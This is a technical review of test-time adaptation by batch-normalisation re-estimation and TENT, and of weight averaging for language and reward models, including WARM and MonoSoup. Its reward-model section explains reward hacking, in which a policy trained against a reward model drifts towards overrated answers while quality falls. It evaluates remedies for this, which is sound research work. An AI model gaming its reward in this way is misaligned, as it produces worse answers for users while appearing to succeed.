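The idea comes from domain adaptation. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) passed batches of 64 photos through an ImageNet network. Each batch came from either Caltech-256 or Bing image search, which covered the same classes. A linear classifier given only one layer's means and variances could identify a batch's source almost perfectly. Li and colleagues concluded that a network stores information about labels in its weights and information about the domain in its BN statistics. Their method, adaptive batch normalisation (AdaBN), has no settings to tune. It replaces each channel's stored mean and variance with the values measured on the target images.

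On Office-31, a dataset of images of office objects from three domains, AdaBN raised mean accuracy from 75.5% to 76.7%. Accuracy rose by up to 3.9 points for three of the six pairs of source and target domains and fell slightly for the other three. The gain was much larger when Li and colleagues trained a network to find clouds in images from one satellite and tested it on images from two others. AdaBN raised the overlap between predicted and true cloud regions from 39.0% to 64.5% on one satellite and from 14.5% to 29.7% on the other. These conditions are nearly ideal for the method, because a different sensor changes the colours and value range of every image in much the same way.

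AdaBN does not change the network's weights. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes AutoDIAL, a generalisation of AdaBN in which the target data also help to train the weights. AutoDIAL therefore requires target data during training, which are usually unavailable for a deployed model.

In 2020, three groups recomputed batch-normalisation statistics on corrupted images. Nado, Padhy and colleagues, in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, recomputed them for every test batch. Benz, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, recomputed them once, on 32 images with the same corruption. Schneider and colleagues combined the new statistics with the source statistics.

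### Why corruptions change the statistics

Suppose a channel in the first layer computes the difference between two neighbouring pixels, which makes it a crude edge detector. Halving an image's contrast halves every difference, so the channel's variance falls to a quarter. Blur also lowers the variance because it makes neighbouring pixels more alike. Independent noise with variance $v$ on each pixel adds $2v$ to the channel's variance. Extra brightness cancels out in this channel, but it raises the mean of any channel whose filter weights have a positive sum.

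A change in the variance of one layer's activations also changes the mean that later layers receive. If a channel's values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network then sets negative values to zero, the mean becomes $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx 0.4\sigma$. Noise that doubles $\sigma$ therefore doubles this mean. Nado and colleagues found that corrupted images pushed the activations of a ResNet-20 outside the ranges they had covered in training. The network's predicted probabilities tended to get worse as this mismatch grew.

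Re-estimation can undo some of these changes exactly. Suppose a corruption turns each value $z$ of a channel into $az+b$, with $a>0$. If the channel had mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it now has mean $a\mu+b$ and standard deviation $a\sigma$, and standardising with the new statistics gives

$$\frac{(az+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Recomputing the statistics requires no labels, because means and variances depend only on the inputs, and no gradients, because it does not optimise anything. It cancels changes of contrast and brightness in the first layer, so the output is the same as for the clean image, provided that no pixels reach the limits of black or white.

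Noise does not have this form, so new statistics restore the overall size of the signal but leave the noise in it. If noise adds three times the channel's original variance, only a quarter of the variance after standardisation comes from the image. Benz and colleagues tested a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 images with medium Gaussian noise. New statistics raised accuracy from 33.4% to 62.3%, but a network trained on such noise reached 87.6%.

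The statistics can also be replaced in only one part of the network. For a ResNet-50 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 74.0% with the old statistics and 83.1% with new ones throughout. Replacing only those in the first third of the network gave 83.7%, and only those in the last third 74.5%. Correcting the early layers probably restores the signals that later layers receive, so their old statistics fit again.

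The mean and the variance usually have to change together. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 scored 39.2% with the old statistics, 37.2% with only new means, 34.2% with only new variances and 48.7% with both. The small CIFAR-10 networks were an exception; a ResNet-20 scored 73.0% with both but 79.3% with only new variances. The argument about standardisation does not explain this result.

### Blending source and target statistics

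A mean and variance from a handful of images are unreliable. Schneider and colleagues therefore use the source statistics $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ as a starting estimate and blend them with the statistics $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ of $n$ target images:

$$\bar\mu=w\,\mu_s+(1-w)\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=w\,\sigma_s^2+(1-w)\,\sigma_t^2,\qquad w=\frac{N}{N+n}.$$

The setting $N$ weights the source statistics as if they came from $N$ images, so the statistics of a target batch of $n$ images receive a weight of $n/(N+n)$. Suppose $N$ is 16 and a channel has a source mean of 0 and a target mean of 3. A batch of 8 images gives a blended mean of $\frac{8}{24}\times 3=1.0$. A single image gives $\frac{1}{17}\times 3\approx 0.18$, so the network hardly adapts. With $N=0$ the layer uses only the target statistics, and with a very large $N$ it uses almost only the source statistics.

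The best $N$ depends on how far the channel has moved. If the $n$ images give independent values, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ now stand for the true target values, the expected squared error of the blended mean is

$$\frac{N^2(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2+n\,\sigma_t^2}{(N+n)^2},$$

which is one part of a bound that Schneider and colleagues derive for the whole blend. This error is smallest at $N=\sigma_t^2/(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2$, whatever the batch size. The value $N=16$ therefore suits a channel whose mean has moved by a quarter of a standard deviation. The channel in the example has moved much further, and if its standard deviation is 1, the best $N$ is about 0.1. A network has thousands of channels that move by different amounts, so any single $N$ is a compromise. Schneider and colleagues suggest values from 8 to 128 when fewer than 32 images are available.

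The table gives the mean corruption error (mCE) of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. Lower is better, and the network scores 76.7 without adaptation.

| Target images, $n$ | $N=1$ | $N=16$ | $N=64$ | $N=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 63.2 |
| 128 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 61.6 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 62.1 | 61.9 |

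With one target image and $N=1$, which gives the source statistics only half the weight, the network makes more errors than AlexNet. Using $N=16$ with one image lowers the mCE by 5.3. Giving the source statistics a little weight still helps with hundreds of target images, though only slightly.

A model can also estimate the statistics gradually from images that arrive one at a time. Schneider and colleagues report that a running average over the test images worked nearly as well as adapting to the full set, even with a batch size of 1. Nado and colleagues reused the statistics from the first batch of each corruption for all later batches, which reduced performance only slightly. The statistics should therefore come from the same corruption as the image, but they need not come from the same batch.

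### Results on corrupted images

Benz and colleagues tested six standard architectures on ImageNet-C, with 32 images for each estimate. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Source statistics | New statistics | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 35.4 | 45.5 | 10.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 32.9 | 41.8 | 8.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 39.2 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 46.3 | 51.7 | 5.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 47.1 | 53.9 | 6.8 |
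| DenseNet-161 | 47.6 | 54.7 | 7.1 |

Schneider and colleagues obtained 50.7% for the ResNet-50 with all 50,000 images of each corruption, so the first 32 images provide most of the possible gain. Adaptation lowered the mCE of all 25 architectures they tested, typically by about 10 points. Nado and colleagues reached an mCE of 60.3 with a ResNet-50 and batches of 100. Three separate groups found effects of similar size.

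Recomputing the statistics adds to the gains from robust training. In experiments by Benz and colleagues, it improved a ResNet-50 trained with two strong augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, from 58.1% to 63.3%. It also combines well with ensembles. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the probabilities predicted by Nado and colleagues' ensemble of ten networks hardly got worse as the corruptions became more severe.

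Schneider and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 with re-estimated BN statistics was more robust than two versions without BN, which suggests that re-estimation does more than repair damage caused by BN itself. One version uses group normalisation, which computes statistics within each image, and the other uses Fixup, a way of choosing the starting weights that makes normalisation unnecessary. Their mCEs were 72.4 and 72.0, better than the 76.7 of the unadapted BN network but much worse than the 62.2 it reached after adaptation. Networks without BN seem to suffer from the same shifts, but they have no stored statistics that a developer could replace.

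### Mild corruptions, natural shifts and large-scale pretraining

Replacing good statistics with noisy estimates can lower accuracy. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) reports that re-estimating the statistics on batches of 200 images raised a wide ResNet's mean accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 from 73.5% to 85.6%. The gain was 25.9 points for noise, 14.4 for blur, 7.3 for digital corruptions such as JPEG compression, and 4.6 for weather. But accuracy fell in 7 of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. These were all mild changes of brightness, fog, contrast or focus, on which the unadapted network already scored at least 90%.

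The losses in that study were small, for example 0.8 points for the mildest brightness change. Benz and colleagues found larger losses with a ResNet-20 and 32 images per estimate. At medium severity, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 82.6% for brightness and from 76.1% to 68.8% for JPEG compression.

Natural shifts are a harder test. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of ResNet-50s from Schneider and colleagues. The "mixed" set is ImageNet-C with all corruptions and severities shuffled together.

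| Test set | BN, source statistics | BN, new statistics | Group normalisation | Fixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.8 | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 21.8 | 24.0 | 29.2 | 28.5 |
| ImageNet-C, mixed | 38.9 | 39.1 | 42.7 | 43.2 |

The gain on ImageNet-R is larger than the 2.1 points that SWAD achieved there, although SWAD used no target images. On ObjectNet the gain is small, and both networks without BN do better. ObjectNet varies the viewpoint and background between pictures, so the pictures share no single change that new means and variances could correct. The mixed set confirms this explanation, because it contains the same corruptions on which the method works well when they come separately.

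On ImageNet-V2, which closely imitates the original test set, Schneider and colleagues found no gain from new statistics. In the experiments of Nado and colleagues, accuracy there fell from 62.0% to 58.3%, though the network's confidence matched its accuracy slightly better. Schneider and colleagues found that accuracy returned to its unadapted level when the batches were large enough, so noise in the estimated statistics probably caused most of that loss. New statistics were practically useless on ImageNet-A, where Nado and colleagues measured a rise in accuracy from 1.80% to 1.87% with a DenseNet-121. Schneider and colleagues infer that the learned features are the main problem on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

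Large-scale pretraining can also remove the benefit. Recomputing the statistics improved the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. The same architecture pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and a larger version got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues saw similar harm with Noisy Student, a network that learned from a collection of 300 million images. They suggest that such a collection already contains many images resembling the corrupted ones, so the stored statistics are more informative than those from a small test batch.

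### Batches with skewed classes or several domains

BN statistics depend on what the images show as well as on how they look. Suppose a unit averages 2 on class A and 0 on class B, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. In a balanced batch the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.1, so after standardisation class A averages 0.9 and class B −0.9. In a batch that contains only class A, the mean is 2, and subtracting it removes the signal that distinguished A from B. The A images then average 0, and about half of them have negative values, which in training indicated class B. Dividing by the smaller standard deviation makes this worse, because it enlarges the differences among the A images to more than twice their usual size.

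Such batches are common. A herd passing a camera trap produces many pictures of one species in a row. A larger batch doesn't help if the whole batch comes from the same herd. Schneider and colleagues advise shuffling the test images before measuring the statistics, but this is possible only if the images are already stored and nobody needs an immediate answer.

*Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) tested batch sizes from 1 to 2,048 on data that change over time. Methods that rely on normalisation statistics collapsed when they had too few samples per step. The paper attributes these methods' weakness under imbalanced classes to their dependence on the current batch.

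A change of domain causes a similar problem. In *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview*, a network learns several labelled domains in turn and then adapts to unlabelled images from the next one. Across six benchmarks, the median adaptation method raised a ResNet's accuracy on the new domain from 30.4% to 56.4%, but accuracy on the domain it had just learned fell by 27.5 points. Nearly all of this drop came from standardising the earlier domain's images with the new domain's statistics, since the drop was only 0.6 points when each test batch came from one domain and used its own statistics.

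### Malicious inputs

Batch statistics make each prediction depend on the other images in the batch, which matters when a service combines requests from different users. If a channel's values rise by 20 in 5 images of a batch of 100, the batch mean rises by 1, which changes the standardised values of the other 95 images.

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) demonstrated such attacks, in which an attacker submits specially altered images to make the model misclassify someone else's unaltered image. On ImageNet-C, targeted attacks succeeded more than 92% of the time when 5% of the batch was malicious.

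How likely this is in practice depends on what the attacker knows. *MedBN* (2024) mainly considers an attacker who knows the model, the adaptation method, the defence, the whole batch and its labels. Few real attackers would know all of this. The paper's defence estimates the statistics from medians, which a few extreme values barely affect. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) studies a more realistic setting, in which attackers and ordinary users query the same online model and an attack succeeds if it causes errors for the ordinary users.

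### Repairs

Blending limits the damage from a skewed batch as well as from a small one. In the example with classes A and B, suppose the source mean is 1 and $N$ is 16. A batch of 8 A images gives a blended mean of 1.33, so class A still lies 0.67 above it. With 64 A images, the blended mean is 1.8 and class A lies only 0.2 above it. Blending with a fixed $N$ therefore protects against short runs of one class but not long ones.

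A second approach starts from each image's own statistics. MixNorm, as *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes it, estimates statistics for every test image separately and refines them with a moving average over earlier images, so it works with any batch size. NOTE uses an instance-aware BN layer that corrects the normalisation for images that look out-of-distribution. *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (2023) found this layer effective against class imbalance but very sensitive to its settings.

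NOTE also keeps a small memory of past test images, balanced by predicted class. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) explains that this imitates a shuffled stream, and that the RoTTA method uses a similar pool when adjusting its BN statistics. In the example, a memory holding equal numbers of A and B images would bring the mean back to 1. But the balance depends on the network's own predictions, so frequent misclassifications can skew the memory too.

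For mixed domains, *Bridging the Gap* proposes recording simple image statistics for each domain. Its method, DOSE, estimates the probability that a test image comes from the new domain and applies the adaptation in proportion to that probability. Median accuracy on the new domain was 55.1%, nearly as high as with full adaptation, and accuracy on the domain just learned fell by only 0.5 points.

A network can also avoid batch statistics altogether. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) adapts to one image at a time, for which BN is ineffective, so its main experiments use group normalisation. Group normalisation avoids unreliable batch estimates and normalises each image independently of the others. But it loses the gain from re-estimating BN statistics, which on ImageNet-C is larger than the advantage of group normalisation over unadapted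 BN.

### TENT

Re-estimation changes only the mean and variance of a BN layer. TENT, from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, also trains the scale and shift parameters, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Because it has no labels, it minimises the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 for a prediction of 50% each and 0.33 for 90% and 10%. For each batch, TENT proceeds as follows:

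1. Compute new BN statistics from the batch, layer by layer, and predict the labels.
2. Calculate the mean entropy of the predictions.
3. Take one gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower it. The change takes effect from the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the weights, and all other weights stay fixed. Wang and colleagues train only these parameters because changing all the weights could make the network diverge from what it learned in training, and would be too sensitive and inefficient at test time. They minimise the mean entropy of a whole batch because a network can always lower the entropy of a single prediction by giving all the probability to the class it already ranks highest. This is harder when the same parameters apply to every image in the batch.

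TENT is based on the idea that confident predictions are more often correct, even on corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, recomputing the statistics alone gave an error rate of 49.9%, and TENT lowered it to 44.0%. On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10, the error rate was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with recomputed statistics and 14.3% with TENT, so recomputing the statistics accounted for nearly 90% of the improvement.

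Entropy minimisation fails if the network starts out mostly wrong, because it then makes wrong predictions more confident. A network trained on handwritten digits had an error rate of 71.3% on photos of house numbers, and TENT raised it to 79.8%. In the study by Guha Majumdar and Saha, TENT also did slightly more harm than re-estimation on mild corruptions. For the mildest brightness change, performance fell by 1.1 points with TENT and 0.8 with re-estimation.

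Two successors, EATA and SAR, restrict the updates. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), EATA updates the model only on test images with low prediction entropy, and SAR also steers the model towards a flat region of the entropy loss. SAR applies the idea behind sharpness-aware minimisation to a loss that doesn't use labels.

### Re-estimation as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

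Recomputing the statistics is still a standard part of adaptation methods for networks with BN. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) calls it a common strategy and reports that its own method generally did worse with fixed source statistics. *Bridging the Gap* attributes most of the gain of test-time methods on BN networks to recomputing the statistics.

The comparison by Guha Majumdar and Saha supports that claim on CIFAR-10-C. Re-estimation alone gained 12.2 points, EATA 12.3 and TENT 13.3. EATA's results differed from those of plain re-estimation by only 0.09 points on average, so in this setting its filter removed almost all of the effect of the gradient steps. The study covers one network and one benchmark, with shuffled batches that each contain a single corruption. On ImageNet-C, TENT's additional gain was larger, at 5.9 points.

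Larger batches helped re-estimation in every case that Guha Majumdar and Saha tested. Its accuracy, averaged over six corruptions, rose from 82.3% with batches of 32 to 83.4% with 128 and 83.6% with 512. TENT was most accurate with batches of 128, possibly because larger batches leave fewer gradient steps for the same number of images. None of the methods collapsed over a stream of 256 batches with changing corruptions.

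Much recent research concerns streams in which batch statistics are of little use. In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) adapt a network to one image at a time, with the images either shuffled or sorted by class. Their method, OriTTA, uses the trained classifier to calculate the point where each class's features should lie. It then adjusts the normalisation layers' parameters to move test features towards the point for their predicted class, and restores the original network if the predictions start to concentrate on a few classes.

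In one test, a ResNet-50 received ImageNet-C images one at a time in shuffled order. Its mean accuracy was 49.6% with OriTTA, 46.9% with the best competing method and 24.1% with TENT. OriTTA had the highest mean accuracy in all 16 combinations of network, stream order and reset rule that Hwang and colleagues tested. On foggy images, recent competitors collapsed in up to two thirds of 100 runs, while OriTTA did not collapse in any.

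Any new method for BN networks should therefore have to beat re-estimation when a shuffled batch from one domain is available. Beating this baseline on single images or ordered streams proves little. Re-estimation does not apply to transformers with layer normalisation, which store no statistics of the training domain.

### Adaptation or regularisation

Re-estimating the statistics is adaptation rather than regularisation, because it happens after training and leaves the weights unchanged. Regularisers usually also improve accuracy on new data from the training distribution, but re-estimation does not. On ordinary ImageNet images, accuracy with re-estimated statistics only approaches accuracy with the stored ones as the batches grow.

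The adaptation does include some regularisation, however. The $N$ imaginary source images in the blend pull an uncertain estimate of the statistics towards a known value, much as weight decay pulls weights towards zero, but they restrict that estimate rather than the fit to the training data.

The single-image version, with $n=1$ and a fixed $N$, is a borderline case. It would be admissible in domain generalisation because the prediction depends only on the image and on numbers stored before deployment. The same is true of the method of Segu and colleagues, which compares each image with the stored statistics of every source domain. The single-image version lowers the mCE of a ResNet-50 to 71.4, from 76.7 with the stored statistics alone. Lowering it further, to about 62, requires other images from the target, which makes the method test-time adaptation. *Bridging the Gap* uses a different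 criterion in its main protocol, which lets methods adapt to unlabelled images beforehand but does not let them use statistics from the batch under evaluation.

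## Weight averaging in language models and reward models

Most language models are transformers, which normalise signals without comparing one input with another. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, a normalisation layer receives a list of numbers $h$ and rescales it using only the numbers in that list. The two common versions are layer normalisation and the simpler RMS (root mean square) normalisation:

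$$\mathrm{LN}(h)=\gamma\odot\frac{h-\mathrm{mean}(h)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(h)+\epsilon}}+\beta,\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h)=\gamma\odot\frac{h}{\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}(h^2)+\epsilon}} .$$

Layer normalisation turns the list (1, 3) into (−1, 1) before applying the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. If averaging two networks halves the list to (0.5, 1.5), the layer still produces (−1, 1). It calculates the mean and variance afresh for every token, so there are no stored statistics to freeze during fine-tuning, recompute after averaging or re-estimate on new data. The scale and shift are ordinary weights, and developers average them with the rest. Weight averaging is therefore the only one of the two remedies for distribution shift that carries over to language models.

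### Reward models and drifting answers

A reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single score for an answer. Developers use it to train another language model, called the policy, to give answers that people prefer. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked the better one. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y^+$ is the preferred answer, training minimises

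$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

A lead of one point thus corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that the labeller prefers that answer.

The reward model learns from a fixed set of answers, but the policy's answers change as it trains, so the reward model must score text increasingly unlike its training data. This differs from the shift between photographs and sketches, because training steers the policy towards any answer with a high score, including those that the reward model overrates. The score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

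Inconsistent labels make the problem worse. Labellers for InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. They may also fall back on simple criteria such as length or politeness, which the reward model then learns.

### WARM

*WARM* (weight averaged reward models; Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) adapted diverse weight averaging (DiWA) to reward models. The procedure is the same as in DiWA, except that the starting point is a language model fine-tuned on example answers, a scoring layer replaces the classifier, and every copy learns from the same preference pairs in a different order. In a variant called Baklava, the copies start from different checkpoints of the earlier fine-tuning run.

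Averaging the weights of several reward models should reduce reward hacking if the models make different errors. Suppose a good summary deserves one point more than a bad one, but one of six reward models overrates the bad summary by three points. Used alone, that model scores the bad summary two points higher. If averaging the weights acts like averaging the scores, the error shrinks to half a point and the good summary scores higher. If all six models make the same error, averaging doesn't reduce it.

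Ramé and colleagues also expect weight averaging to memorise fewer wrong labels than an ensemble. They extend the model of Lin and colleagues, in which each network selects some features and then classifies with them. Let $p_j$ be the probability that a training run learns feature $j$. As the number of runs grows, the feature's influence in an ensemble becomes proportional to $p_j$. Weight averaging scales the feature by $p_j$ in both the selector and the classifier, so its influence becomes proportional to $p_j^2$. A feature that every run learns keeps its full influence under both methods, while one that a fifth of the runs learn keeps 0.2 of its influence in the ensemble and 0.04 in the weight average. Most features that help a network memorise a mislabelled pair should be ones that few runs learn.

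The same formula shows a danger of weight averaging, which favours features that all runs learn even if they don't hold in all domains. Suppose every run learns to reward length, but only half learn to check facts. Length then has twice as much influence as fact-checking in the ensemble, and four times as much in the weight average. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that WARM is likely to reproduce a preference for length if each reward model has it.

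### Tests on summaries

Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on summaries of Reddit posts, with preference pairs labelled by a large language model, PaLM-L. The training summaries came from versions of GPT-3 and the 92,000 test pairs came from several PaLM models, so the test involves a distribution shift. When they interpolated between two reward models, the weight average closely matched the ensemble and was more accurate than the two models on average. All the scores lay between about 75.8% and 76.5%, so the gain was less than one percentage point. Averaging two checkpoints from one run helped less than averaging separate runs, and WARM omits it.

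In a second experiment, they swapped 25% of the training labels. The weight average agreed with the swapped labels less often than the ensemble did, which indicates less memorisation. It was also slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs, but more accurate on the new summaries. They call the advantage on new summaries large, but for the pair of models they plot, all scores on those summaries were between about 70.8% and 71.6%.

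The benefit was much clearer when the reward model was used to select answers or train a policy, perhaps because both processes favour answers that the reward model overrates. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a policy generates $N$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Ramé and colleagues used $N$ up to 1,000 and measured quality with a larger reward model, which had been pretrained on different data and was 80.1% accurate on the new summaries. By this measure, WARM with two models beat each of those models and their ensemble, and WARM with six did better still. PaLM-L preferred WARM's choices to randomly chosen summaries up to 92.5% of the time.

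They then trained policies by reinforcement learning. With every reward model, the policy's quality, as scored by the larger model, first rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. Averaging more reward models delayed the collapse. After 3,500 steps, a policy trained with six averaged models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained for 3,000 steps with the best single model. Averaging ten models delayed the collapse further but did not raise peak quality, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate.

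These results are evidence of robustness to shift, since the advantage persisted as the policy's answers drifted. They have three weaknesses:

- PaLM-L judged the win rates and had also labelled the training data, so the rates measure agreement with that labeller rather than with human readers.
- The ensemble had only two members, to save computation, so no ensemble matches the six-model average.
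- Ramé and colleagues ranked the reward models by accuracy on the new summaries, which uses labelled data from outside the training distribution. The best single model had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but a developer without such labels might choose worse models.

### Later tests of WARM

In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used WARM as a baseline for their method, EPPO, which lowers the reward when the size of the signal passing through the policy's last layer changes too much. They trained policies from Llama3-8B and asked GPT-4 to compare the answers. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred EPPO to each alternative, so a lower figure means a stronger alternative. AlpacaFarm contains prompts from outside the training distribution.

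| Alternative to EPPO | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 76 | 78 | 68 | 66 |
| Ensemble, mean score | 64 | 66 | 57 | 52 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 48 | 63 | 45 | 56 |
| Ensemble, penalty for disagreement | 59 | 64 | 49 | 40 |
| WARM | 56 | 57 | 53 | 43 |

WARM did better than a single reward model on all four sets, but its advantage was smallest on AlpacaFarm, at 15 points compared with 20 to 23 elsewhere. The comparison is indirect, because WARM and the single reward model were each compared with EPPO, not with each other. On AlpacaFarm, WARM also did worse than the two ensembles that respond to disagreement between their members. Ramé and colleagues had listed as a limitation that a weight average produces only one score, so it cannot lower the reward when its members disagree.

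Weight averaging is also limited because the averaged models must share their pretraining. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds are more robust to optimisation than ensembles that differ only in fine-tuning. Weight averaging can use only the diversity that comes from fine-tuning. Even models with different pretraining seeds share some failures, so *Helping or Herding?* (2023) concludes that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that existing remedies, including WARM, could not fully prevent training from amplifying a bias in the preference data without lowering answer quality.

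### Keeping answers varied

Averaging can also improve the policy itself. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, studied models that solve mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning. A developer can let such a model attempt a problem several times and then choose among the answers. If $\rho_x$ is the chance that one attempt at problem $x$ succeeds, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is

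$$\text{Pass@}K(x)=1-(1-\rho_x)^K .$$

A model that solves each of two problems half the time has a mean Pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that always solves one and never the other. With four attempts at each problem, the first model reaches 94% and the second stays at 50%. Fine-tuning tends to make a model more like the second. Dang and colleagues found that Pass@1 kept rising during fine-tuning, while Pass@$K$ for larger $K$ peaked early and then fell. The model increasingly repeated a single line of reasoning for each problem, whether right or wrong.

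Their remedy is a variant of WiSE-FT that averages the latest checkpoint equally with an early fine-tuning checkpoint, usually from the end of the first epoch, instead of with the pretrained model. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B for ten epochs on rephrased questions from the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH, and estimated each success rate from 100 attempts. For a range of mixing weights, the interpolated model had a higher Pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher Pass@$K$ than the early one. On the 500 test problems in MATH500, the interpolated Gemma model scored 5–7% better than the last checkpoint when a majority vote or a separate reward model chose among its answers. This advantage grew with the number of attempts.

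Dang and colleagues explain the result with an upper bound on the mean Pass@$K$ over all problems:

$$\mathbb{E}_x[\text{Pass@}K(x)]\le 1-\Big(\big(\mathbb{E}_x[1-\rho_x]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_x(\rho_x)\Big)^{K/2}.$$

They call the mean error rate the bias and the spread of success rates across problems the variance. These differ from the bias and variance in the ensemble explanation, where the variance is over training runs. Fine-tuning lowered the bias but raised the variance. Sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, did the reverse, and interpolation lowered both.

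The interpolated model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching a higher Pass@1 with less data than either the last checkpoint or an early one. Dang and colleagues proved that, in a simple model with several equally good actions, standard reinforcement learning eventually settles on one of them. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevents this, but cannot make the policy's choice among the good actions more varied than it was at the start.

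This is mainly a gain in diversity, not in robustness to shift. The training questions were rephrased versions of problems from the same datasets as the test questions, so the tests were in-distribution. Dang and colleagues also ran one test they call out-of-distribution, in which they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 mathematics, science and coding questions and tested it on AIME24, a school mathematics competition. Interpolation again raised both Pass@1 and Pass@$K$. But the training data already contained mathematics, and the competition has only 30 problems, so the result is weak evidence about performance on data of a different kind.

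### MonoSoup on Qwen models

MonoSoup, which reweights the strong and weak directions of a fine-tuning update, has been tested more directly. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B three times on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They report gains of 9.2 points over the model before fine-tuning on two variants of GSM8K that they treat as out-of-distribution. Compared with the fine-tuned models, MonoSoup added 0.7 to 1.9 points on those variants. The mean gain was 1.2 points across all three tests treated as out-of-distribution and 0.9 points across the two in-distribution tests. The researchers acknowledge that the out-of-distribution tests differ mainly in difficulty.

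They therefore ran a second experiment with a model fine-tuned only on English mathematics. MGSM contains the same school mathematics problems in several languages, so the language varies at constant difficulty. The other tests cover subjects absent from the fine-tuning data. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | MonoSoup | Gain over fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, English mathematics | 42.1 | 44.8 | 48.9 | 4.1 |
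| MGSM, English | 45.2 | 40.4 | 47.6 | 7.2 |
| MGSM, mean of seven other languages | 30.7 | 29.1 | 31.8 | 2.7 |
| ARC-Challenge, science | 31.5 | 32.9 | 33.1 | 0.2 |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 37.4 | 37.9 | 37.9 | −0.1 |
| MMLU, humanities | 36.7 | 39.8 | 41.9 | 2.1 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 47.6 | 52.5 | 55.4 | 2.8 |

MonoSoup improved on the fine-tuned model in six of the seven other languages, all but Chinese, and beat the pretrained model on average. Each language has only 250 problems, so a score near 30% has a standard error of about 3 points, and most of the gains in individual languages could be due to chance.

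MonoSoup's gains were largest on English mathematics, the subject and language of the fine-tuning data. In CLIP, by contrast, it helped far more under distribution shift than on ImageNet. Here it seems to bring a general improvement that partly carries over to new languages and subjects. The experiment did not compare MonoSoup with WiSE-FT, so shrinking the whole update equally might have worked just as well.

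MonoSoup helped less after LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources by restricting each layer's update to a few directions, here eight. This leaves few weak directions for MonoSoup to reweight. The LoRA model scored 31.9% on GSM8K, about ten points below the pretrained model, and MonoSoup recovered only 0.7 points. It raised scores on four MGSM languages by 1.8 points on average.

### Merging public models

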